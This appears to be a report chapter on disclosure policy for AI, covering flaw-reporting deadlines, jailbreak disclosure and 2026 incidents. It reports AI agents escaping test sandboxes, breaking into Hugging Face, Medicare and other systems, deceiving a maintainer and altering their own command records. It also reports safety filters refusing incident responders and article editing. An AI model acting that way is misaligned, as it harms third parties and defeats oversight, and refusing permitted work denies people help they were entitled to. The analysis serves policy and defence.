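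Project Zero has now dropped the grace period. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on November 13 that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it. The period will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. The few exceptions are for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that others have made public, and cases where the vendor asks for publication. The team will still make rare exceptions for hardware.

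Under the previous rule, a vendor that met the 90-day deadline got another 30 days for customers to install the fix (Willis, 2025). Willis also introduced a trial in which Project Zero names the affected product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw, but publishes nothing that would help an attacker find it.

To illustrate the change, suppose a small software company with 3,000 shops as customers supplies the order page for Plumtree, the bakery from the capture-the-flag exercise. A researcher who follows Project Zero's rule reports the page's flaw on December 7, 2026. The company has until March 7, 2027, to publish a fix and get the shops to install it. An engineer finds the faulty line in an afternoon, but because of testing and the holidays, the fix doesn't go out until day 20.

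Under the old rule, the researcher would have published the details 30 days after the fix, on day 50. Under the new one, the shops have until day 90, so the first stage of the new policy gives customers of a quick vendor more time. If the fix had come on day 85, the shops would have had five days before publication instead of 30. From 2028, a fix on day 20 will leave them ten days.

Silvanovich thinks those extra days gave customers a false sense of security. An attacker can compare the fixed program with the old one and, with a language model's help, work out the flaw almost at once. Project Zero also used to report a few flaws a year in some products but now finds several a week. It no longer has time to negotiate with the vendor over each one, so it has stopped judging whether a vendor's fix is good enough to affect the deadline.

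Anthropic is shortening the deadline it gives vendors for flaws its researchers and models find in their software. Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the deadline will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest on January 1, 2027. Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a bug, another probably can too, so reporting it privately no longer keeps it secret. Some open-source developers go further and would make such reports public immediately so that more people can help with the fix.

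There is less evidence for shortening deadlines than these announcements suggest. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, reports no noticeable change so far in how long vendors take to fix a flaw or in how soon attacks follow disclosure. The attack figures come from a US government catalog that lists a flaw only once there is reliable evidence of an attack, so they may leave out attacks that went undetected. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery but gives no rate. The shorter deadlines are a reasonable bet on what attackers will do, made before the attack records showed much change.

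Someone also has to enforce a deadline, and Anthropic admits that it has left some serious reports unpublished after 90 days. It is giving the maintainers 30 more days. The extension may be kind to overworked volunteers, but a vendor that expects one has less reason to hurry.

### GPT-2 and "responsible disclosure"

OpenAI broke with machine learning researchers' habit of publishing immediately on February 14, 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few sentences of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published a paper about it but released only a version less than a tenth that size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

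OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the older name for coordinated disclosure. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5. In between, it gave several universities access so they could study how people might misuse the model and how to detect text it generated.

Many machine learning researchers objected to OpenAI withholding GPT-2. Some suspected a publicity stunt, and many newspapers did run stories about an AI too dangerous to release. Others complained that they couldn't check OpenAI's results or build good detectors without the model. They said withholding it would mostly hurt academics, since a government or a rich company could train its own. Hugh Zhang, in the online magazine The Gradient, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which the public had learned to live with because everyone knew what it could do.

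The critics were right that secrecy wouldn't last. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, released a full-size replica and estimated that anyone could train one for about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then the replica had been available for more than two months without causing the large volume of fake text that OpenAI had worried about, though this doesn't prove that the delay was pointless.

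The release was an odd imitation of security practice because OpenAI had no vendor to notify and was not waiting for a fix. It was worried about readers' willingness to believe fluent text, a weakness nobody could fix by November.

### Why security's answer may not transfer

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe observed that people debating whether to publish AI research had borrowed their ideas, and often their conclusions, from the older argument over disclosing software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers couldn't assume the same about publishing their own work.

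In their framework, whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on factors such as whether an adequate defense is possible and whether people outside science would have discovered the same thing anyway. The answers differ between fields. They wanted AI researchers to study how several neighboring fields handle dangerous knowledge and then write their own policy.

The bakery's flaw meets the conditions for openness. The company can remove it completely, everyone knows that the company has to write the fix and the shops have to install it, and the shops learn from publication that the fix is urgent. Publication helps attackers only against shops that don't update.

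A weakness in a trained model can be hard to fix. In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, published an automated method for bypassing the safeguards that stop language models from giving dangerous answers. They had developed it on models anyone could download, but it often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard too. They told the main companies shortly before publishing. The companies could block the examples in the paper, but attackers could use the method to generate as many new ones as they wanted.

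It is unclear what a 90-day deadline would have achieved here. The weakness came from how the models had learned to respond, so there was no faulty line of code to correct. A company could train its next model to resist better or put a filter in front of it, but some attacks would still succeed. The makers of the downloadable models could publish improved versions but couldn't withdraw the copies people already had. The researchers would therefore have faced much the same choice when the deadline expired.

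AI companies tend to make this point when explaining why they don't treat such weaknesses as ordinary bugs. OpenAI's public bug bounty policy describes model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google says the work "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google, because some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) after seeing only a few examples.

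Each side seems to be right about a different point. An AI company can often respond to a report within days, so it has good reason to want one. But it usually can't promise that the weakness is gone, the way a software vendor does when it tells shops to install version 4.2.

Not all weaknesses in AI products are of this kind, either. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, mention a 2024 paper whose authors reported a flaw to OpenAI and published only after the company had dealt with it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) also describes a weakness that was reported privately first, this one in how companies ran their services rather than in what their models had learned. The researchers told 28 model providers in June 2025 and published that November. By October, the paper reports, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had put defenses in place, while some other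 providers declined and several never answered. Ordinary disclosure worked reasonably well for the companies that took part. Customers of the others had to wait for publication to learn that they were exposed, and preventing an indefinite wait of that kind is the old argument for a deadline.

The possibility of independent discovery, which Shevlane and Dafoe raise, also weakens the case for secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research that found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple methods that were already public. If an attacker can find a jailbreak that easily, hiding one more protects very little. Secrecy makes more sense for a rare method that works on many models, especially if it gets them to help with weapons.

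*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) is more optimistic about borrowing from security. It points out that security researchers also faced hostile companies and legal threats before disclosure rules existed, and argues that a clear, written process would build trust between AI companies and the people who study their products. This doesn't really contradict Shevlane and Dafoe, because AI companies can adopt private reporting to a named recipient even when a flaw has no clean fix.

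People who find flaws in AI systems often have no clear place to report them. Piao, Li and Woods examined the policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36 percent had no established channel for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to such weapons, but participants have to sign agreements that forbid publication indefinitely. Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses the company has already resolved. A roughly similar arrangement, without the contracts, drove people to Bugtraq in 1993.

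Anthropic has a more open channel for jailbreaks that get hacking help from its model Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish once the timing is settled. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want that approach extended to other dangers. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would tell every affected company at once, set a limited embargo and then let the finder publish at least a general account. It wouldn't make the weaknesses easier to fix, but finders would know whom to contact. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process.

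### Do researchers give notice?

Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology from 2019 to 2024, all from the main archive of computational linguistics. None included a statement that the authors had coordinated disclosure with a vendor before publishing, and about half didn't discuss ethics at all.

Many of the 80 papers had no obvious vendor to notify. Some attacked small models the researchers had trained themselves, and many used BERT and RoBERTa, freely available models that were years old and no longer close to the state of the art. Some were about defenses. Researchers may also have notified a vendor without saying so in the paper. Still, Lent and colleagues found no statement about notice in any of the 80, even those that studied newer commercial models, where there was clearly a company to write to.

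They give practical reasons for the silence besides the difficulty of fixing a model. Machine learning reviewers like to see an attack tested on many models and languages. A script can run those tests overnight, but somebody has to correspond with each vendor. It isn't clear whom to notify about an open model that its maker no longer maintains. Lent and colleagues still recommend contacting affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper.

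A second survey suggests that the researchers' field is only part of the explanation. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that carry out penetration tests, a subject much closer to traditional security. Nine of the papers described getting around a model's safeguards to make the agent work, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's provider. One team found an ordinary software vulnerability and did report it to the vendor.

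One paper is a limited basis for comparison, but it fits the idea that people who know the rules for disclosing software flaws don't think those rules cover a model's safeguards. These researchers treated getting around the safeguards as a step in setting up the experiment. That may change, since several leading security conferences now require or encourage authors to disclose flaws properly, and all six that Happe and Cito examined reserve the right to reject papers that neglect ethics.

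### The flaws in Artifactory

OpenAI followed the ordinary disclosure process for the flaws its agents had used to escape in July 2026. In its first public statement, on July 21, it mentioned only "internally-hosted third-party software" and said it was working with the vendor on a fix. A week later, OpenAI named the product as JFrog's Artifactory and said it had also reported other flaws its models had found during the review of the incident. Willison (2026) points out that JFrog's release notes for the fixed version list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff.

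Security disclosure worked easily for AI research in this case because the flaws, though found by an AI model, were in ordinary software, with one vendor to tell and a fix that customers could install. Withholding the product's name until the fix was available probably protected other companies that used Artifactory, at least from attackers who would otherwise have known where to look.

Many disclosure policies set a shorter deadline when attackers are already using a flaw, and Anthropic's allows seven days. But no policy seems to have anticipated that the organization reporting the flaws might also be the one exploiting them, as OpenAI's agents had been doing to Artifactory since June. OpenAI could reasonably say that it had stopped its agents and that there was no sign of other attackers. But if its models could find these flaws within days, then, on Anthropic's and Project Zero's reasoning,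 someone else's models could have found them soon after.

### Who should get the strongest models

A model that can find software flaws can help both attackers and the people trying to fix them, so releasing one is a kind of disclosure decision. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. The company gave access through Project Glasswing to selected organizations that build or maintain important software, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

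Glasswing is easier to defend on security grounds than GPT-2's staged release was. The partners had actual bugs to find, and each one they fixed before similar models became common left attackers with one fewer to exploit. In effect, Anthropic embargoed a capability instead of a single flaw. Nobody could set an end date for the embargo because it depended on when competitors would catch up.

Schneier thinks they already have. He points to Kimi K3, a free model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that performs about as well as its American rivals, and to Aisle, a Czech security company that reproduced some of Mythos's results with smaller, cheaper models. He concludes that every attempt to limit access is futile, since any American lead lasts a few months at most. Aisle's test is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Aisle gave the models the relevant stretch of code, and much of the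 work in finding a flaw is knowing where to look. A lead of a few months can also be useful, since three months would be enough time to report and fix a flaw three times over under Project Zero's 2028 rule.

The better argument for broad access is that restrictions get in the way of defenders, as they did at Hugging Face. When its staff began analyzing the July break-in, they sent records of the attack to leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face explained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines.

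Willison found it infuriating that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's own unfiltered models. He and Schneier both say that Claude Fable 5 wouldn't help edit their articles about the incident and handed the editing to a less capable model, which suggests that the filters were catching a good deal of harmless work.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that every defender needs "broad access to AI". His company's business depends on people sharing open models, so he would probably have said this anyway, but his staff's experience is good evidence that filters can block defenders. It is weaker evidence that the refusals did much damage, because Hugging Face had an alternative available and shut the intruders out, and nobody has reported how much time its staff lost.

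A lab can identify defenders in advance and relax the filters for them, so helping defenders doesn't require giving everyone an unfiltered model. OpenAI does this through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, which had added Hugging Face by July 21. (Schneier guessed that Hugging Face's French origins had kept it out of such programs, which seems unlikely given how quickly OpenAI let it in.) Anthropic offers something similar to security professionals and the maintainers of open-source software.

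These programs suit organizations that know they are targets. A volunteer who maintains a small software library, or a hospital's only administrator, already overworked, may not think of applying until an attack has begun, when they have little time to prove their identity to an AI company. They are also the least able to run a large open model themselves. Glasswing has the same bias toward big institutions, though Anthropic now offers to scan important open-source projects for free and send the maintainers what it finds.

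Restricting access makes the most sense when it is brief and the people with early access spend the time fixing things that others depend on. By that standard, Glasswing was justified, even if the head start turned out to be short. Blocking the analysis of an attack that has already happened is much harder to justify, because the attacker already has the commands in the log. Labs could loosen the filter that blocks this analysis for everyone without helping attackers much, though they would need a way to recognize a criminal who presents a new attack as an old one.

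## Disclosing accidents: telling victims, authorities and the public

Incident disclosure means telling victims, authorities and the public that an accident or breach has happened. Someone who finds a software flaw can keep it quiet for 90 days because the flaw may not have hurt anyone yet. But after a breach, an intruder may already have the victims' passwords, and the victims won't know to change them until someone tells them.

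In 2016 Uber treated a data breach as if it were a bug report. Two hackers had downloaded data on 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The public learned of the breach a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted the company's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal inquiry and concealing a crime.

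### What security people expect of a postmortem

A postmortem is a written account of an incident's causes, timeline and remedies. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code, accidentally deleted its main database. Ten days later GitLab published a postmortem with a timeline. It said it had lost about six hours of data, affecting roughly 5,000 projects and 700 new accounts, and admitted that its backups had been failing without anyone noticing. It also listed its remedies in a public tracker, where anyone could check whether they had been completed.

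After a breach, security professionals generally want to know the dates, the number of incidents, who was affected, the cause, and who is responsible for each remedy. They also want some claims that an outsider can check. These expectations come more from custom than from law, but each item has a practical use. Suppose a model under test broke into a bakery's real website. The bakery's owner would need the date first, because many small firms keep their logs for only a few weeks. The owner would also need the number of incidents, to know whether to stop looking after finding one. Other testers would need the cause, to see whether they had made the same mistake.

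Each remedy in a postmortem needs someone responsible for it, because a statement like "we are strengthening our monitoring" commits nobody to anything. The claims also need to be checkable, because the company writing the postmortem usually has the most to lose from it.

### Who found the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday, July 16, and wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It shut the agents out on Monday, so it had presumably found them by then, with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts. It had told law enforcement, and it acknowledged that it didn't know which model was behind the attack.

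OpenAI's first statement, five days later, made it unclear who had discovered the incident. Right after describing how a model had found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But Cameron argues in *The five-day gap*, an analysis for law firms, that the case came to light "because the victim found it first".

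Cameron is right about the order of events but wrong about the date of the detection, which he puts on July 16, the day of the announcement. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI dates its own alert to July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The alert was about agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's research systems, and nobody suspected a connection with Hugging Face.

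The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then realized that both companies were investigating the same incident, because Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

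So Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI detected a later attack on itself and traced it back. OpenAI probably worded its sentence carelessly and wasn't trying to take the credit, because the same statement credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own servers.

OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wrote to Hugging Face on July 17 to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Three days passed before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

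*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) counts from the weekend of the attack. By OpenAI's account, it took nine days, and it told Hugging Face on the day it connected the attack to its agents. For almost all of that time, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, although the headline makes it sound as if the company was keeping silent.

That is a weak defense, because there were earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who led the response in July had not learned how significant this was.

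Hugging Face users had a reason to want that information too. On May 13, an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file. On May 26, agents used other exposed credentials to create a repository and set up a relay to the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity is connected with the July break-in, but the account owners hadn't agreed to any of these uses. OpenAI described these events in the August report, 105 days after the May 13 incident.

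### Days from accident to disclosure

The table counts days from the first known action in each case. Where only the month is known, it gives the shortest and longest possible intervals. A dash marks a missing date. The Hugging Face rows start on July 11, when the agents got into the company's servers. The AISI row covers the GitHub incidents of July 25 to 28. "Late July" means July 21 to 31.

| Incident | First activity | Days to detection | Days to victim's notice | Days to publication |
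|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by Hugging Face | July 11 | 2 | 2 (its own discovery) | 5 |
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI | July 11 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| AISI's cyber range | July 25–28 | 0–3 | — | 7–10 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 84–120 | — | 91–120 |
| Google's three incidents | May | 51–91 | — | 110–140 |
| German wiki | — | — | — | "weeks" |
| Medicare portal | June | — | 63–121 | — |

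Most of the delay in Anthropic's case came before anyone knew about the incidents. TNW dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April, but the review that found them began on July 23. Anthropic published its findings a week later. It found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, at least 182 days after it happened. AISI detected its incident quickly, partly by luck.

Google took longer than OpenAI to publicly acknowledge its incidents. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular, which told Google and the other labs in late July. Google confirmed its incidents on September 18, about 50 days after that warning. OpenAI heard from Irregular on July 29 and published on August 4, six days later.

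Google may have made sure that the victims knew long before it told the public, and giving victims a chance to act matters more than publicizing an accident promptly. But the separate announcements made the incidents harder to interpret. Constantin points out that four labs losing control of four models looks like evidence about what models can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a problem of managing a supplier. Readers couldn't tell which had happened until all four companies had spoken. Even then, the faulty environment didn't explain all of Anthropic's incidents.

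### The German wiki, the Medicare portal and OpenAI's list

In September, Collins (2026) accused OpenAI of keeping quiet about agents that had taken over a German wiki, in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. Collins linked the silence to the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents had behaved in the same way. OpenAI called the incident a "misalignment".

That is a fair description of the agents' behavior, but the people who run a wiki would more naturally call it an intrusion. The choice of word can affect who hears about it, because a security team that finds a break-in expects to notify the system's owner, while a research team that finds a misaligned model expects to fix the training. OpenAI admits that such behavior doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories. It is adding misalignment to its incident response plan, which will specify who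 decides when to notify affected parties.

The delay over Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, was more serious. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

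Those two judgments are compatible, because the owner of a health database needs to establish for itself that a breach was minor, and can do so much better while the logs are recent. Australian privacy law gives an organization 30 days to assess a suspected serious breach of personal data. The government couldn't begin such an assessment until it learned of the incident, which took at least 63 days and perhaps as many as 121.

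By October 16, OpenAI had published a list of 19 cases in which its agents had misbehaved, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reported the latest additions. The list has some value because outsiders can look for patterns in 19 cases that they can't see in one. But it is a poor basis for comparing companies, because a lab that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will have a longer list than one that does neither.

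OpenAI's disclosures were also late. Much of what it published through the summer and fall concerned agents that had misbehaved in the spring, when the people running other labs' tests could have used the warning. A short notice in June is more useful to a victim or another tester than a complete list in October.

### The dispute over Irregular's postmortem

Irregular published its postmortem in August without naming an author. Its critics included Alan Woodward, a computer security professor at the University of Surrey, and two security professionals, Zack Korman and Justin Elze. Centers (2026) wrote in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that the postmortem was "being called 'marketing spin'".

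AISI's incident report, published the same month, describes a similar failure. The table compares the two with the items that security professionals expect.

| Expected item | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Only July 30, when the first customer went public | Tests from July 25 to 28, with the alarm on the morning of July 28 |
| Number of incidents | "A handful of cases", in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations | 19 unapproved actions in 10 of 122 runs, broken down by model |
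| Affected parties | "A few" customers and some unnamed outsiders | GitHub and people connected with a project there |
| Cause | An invented company name that matched a real domain, and unintended internet access | Open internet access without rules for using it, no live monitoring, and an error in some prompts |
| Remedies | The affected test disabled, with more monitoring and manual review and a new internal team to follow | Tighter internet controls, and a rule that staff must justify internet access |
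| Checkable claims | Very few | Specific actions on GitHub, which has confirmed that the agents broke its terms |

Irregular does worse on every point, though the gap is smallest in explaining the cause. It explains how the company name slipped past the staff's usual check, but not how the internet connection came to be open. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* likewise found few details about what the company had fixed.

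The figure of "fewer than 1 in 10,000" is especially unhelpful because Irregular doesn't give the total number of simulations. It means fewer than ten incidents if Irregular ran 100,000 simulations and fewer than 100 if it ran a million. Irregular also offers the reassurance that there is no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems, but its customers were the AI labs. The models had broken into systems belonging to outsiders, and Irregular says only that someone notified them.

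Irregular wrote that it had timed the postmortem "to follow public comments from all relevant customers". It had told the labs in late July, but Google didn't comment until September 18, after the postmortem was published. Either Irregular didn't count Google as a relevant customer or the statement was wrong.

Before the postmortem appeared, reporters asked Irregular whether the publicly known companies were the only ones affected. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson, asked on or before August 7, declined to "go into further details". Martin also notes that Irregular's insistence that there had been no "sophisticated cyber action" seems at odds with Anthropic's account of one model going to "extensive lengths" to publish a malicious package.

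Irregular can argue that it had reason to wait, because its investigation was still running, its customers had already published most of the facts, and it wanted to let them finish their own disclosures. It had disabled the test before the first announcement. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, added that the company had corrected the configuration error on the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

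Irregular also argues persuasively that the runs were hard to find. In a hacking test, nearly everything in the log looks like an attack, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms about behavior that the testers want to see. The bad runs usually went wrong only after hundreds of steps. Labs often want results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read logs.

The comparison with AISI is a little unfair, because AISI was explaining four days of its own tests and had no paying customers to protect, whereas a contractor may lose clients if it discusses their accidents. But Irregular could have published the dates, the total number of incidents and how the connection came to be open without naming any client or victim. The same-day repair is also less impressive because one of Irregular's environments had been open in January, as Anthropic's fourth incident shows. The charge of spin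 is harsh, but the postmortem is mostly reassurance that the problem is over, with little that readers could use to confirm it.

### What the law required

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". TNW gives the law too much credit when it concludes that Europe had settled who must be told, and how fast, before the incidents happened.

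The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that reading strangers' personal data is such a breach, but copying Hugging Face's code fits the definition less easily.

Another difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. OpenAI never intended to sell the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. But the company released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, so it couldn't rely entirely on the exception.

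A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets more definite deadlines. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to property, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. By late August no European authority had said publicly that anyone had notified it of these incidents. Reports to the AI Office can be confidential, so the labs may have reported them without the public knowing.

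California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. New York and Illinois use the same definition. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. None of these fits the Hugging Face attack.

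The fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the third of these conditions would be the hardest to meet. At that time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

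Evidence since then has somewhat strengthened the case for a duty to report. METR found agents altering the records of their own commands, which looks much like deceiving the developer. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. Still, a company's lawyer could reasonably argue that breaking into a website that hosts AI models, with limited financial loss and no injuries, falls far short of 50 deaths.

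The definition oddly excludes the AISI case. Mythos 5 clearly deceived the software maintainer, but the maintainer was a stranger it lied to during a government test, and the definition only covers deceiving the developer, in this case Anthropic. It probably excludes the Medicare breach too, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI.

Even when these state laws require a company to report, it has to provide little more than the date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report more useful details, including how long detection took, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how quickly the company told the victims. They also want reporting to depend on whether an event would change what the government or the public knows about a risk, so companies would often have to report before anyone had been hurt.

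A broader duty could overwhelm agencies with reports of harmless misbehavior, and a company that must report whatever its tests uncover may test less. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum testing requirements to keep companies from cutting back on tests. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports, and let agencies adjust the list of reportable events. A broad duty with these provisions seems better than a definition that makes a company prove deception and catastrophic risk before anyone finds out what happened.

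Existing law puts more pressure on the victim than on the lab. Under European data protection law, an organization normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, whoever the intruder was. According to Cameron, a company may therefore have to notify regulators, clients and insurers while someone else holds the facts that would explain the attack. For five days in July, Hugging Face couldn't say whether criminals, a foreign government or a laboratory had broken in.

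### Reasons to wait or say little

The most common reason for delaying disclosure is that the inquiry isn't finished, and early accounts do contain mistakes. Hugging Face revised its technical account to clarify that the agents had exploited one of Modal's customers, not Modal itself. OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents were looking for test answers, is now in doubt, and Anthropic has withdrawn some of its early claims about what its models believed.

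But most of these errors concerned motives or details, not whether or when something had happened. An unfinished inquiry is a good reason to leave out why a model misbehaved, but not to leave out the date. Hugging Face, for example, published its first notice before it had finished investigating. In it, the company described the intrusion and what it had repaired, advised users to replace their access credentials, and said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar sequence for emergencies, with a simple notice first and a fuller report after the company has dealt with the problem.

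OpenAI followed roughly this sequence, though slowly. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page technical account with the short update that OpenAI published the next day. OpenAI published its full 37-page report on August 26, 36 days after its first statement. The report included a timeline, often precise to the minute, and in it OpenAI admitted that earlier signals could have led to an earlier response.

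Protecting a victim's privacy is a good reason not to publish its name. A small company with a weak website may not want strangers to know that a model got in easily, especially if the weakness hasn't been fixed. But privacy doesn't justify hiding the accident from the victim, who should decide whether to be named. If the victim says no, the lab can still publish the date, the kind of system and what the model did.

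Labs and testers also have good reasons to keep some information secret. If the details of a hacking exercise become public, later models may learn them in training, and the exercise will no longer work as a test. Postmortems should also leave out working exploits and live passwords. The case for withholding OpenAI's prompts is weaker. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omits the exact prompt given to the agents, although ExploitGym comes with standard templates that labs can use as they are or customize. Outsiders need the prompt to judge how aggressive the agents were told to be, and OpenAI didn't respond when Forlini asked about it.

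Companies have another reason to disclose little, though they seldom mention it: candor can be used against them in court. OpenAI wrote in July that it expected incidents of this kind to become more common. Cameron thinks this statement could help a future victim prove that the next incident was foreseeable. A cautious lawyer would have cut it, even though it gave readers a useful warning.

### What voluntary disclosure set off

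OpenAI's announcement of July 21 led Anthropic to search its records and find the incidents at Irregular. By the end of the month, Irregular had told the other labs about theirs. Without the announcement, some of these incidents might have gone unreported for much longer, since the oldest had already been in the logs for half a year.

The strongest argument for disclosing accidents even when no law requires it is that other labs can then check for the same mistake, usually within days. But they have to act on what they read, which AISI didn't do before its July test.

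Voluntary disclosure also puts the most forthcoming companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena warn, they attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. Critics can quote OpenAI's list of 19 cases, for example, but they have no such list from a competitor that never searched its logs.

A later case is more encouraging. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation company, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff, but didn't get any private data, according to Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but they twice worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one.

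Both organizations published accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory even described a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get informed consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that such reports are serving as regulation, and that each side behaved well because it knew the other would publish.

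Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence. The pressure he describes also depends on the victim knowing about the incident. Epoch and Hugging Face knew, but the Australian government did not, so for about three months there was no prospect of it publishing before OpenAI.

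## Outsiders: who may test and investigate AI labs

During the summer, AI labs' models entered other people's computers without permission. Outsiders who want to examine the labs' own systems, however, need permission from the lab that owns them, and the lab can turn away the people most likely to embarrass it. Even AISI depends on the labs' goodwill. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

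Software companies once had much the same power over anyone who tested their products. Many of them have since given some of it up.

### Safe harbors and bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. Netscape started one for its web browser in 1995. In 2016 the US Department of Defense opened some of its public websites to about 1,400 registered participants for a few weeks. They found 138 flaws that qualified for payment, and the department paid them about $75,000.

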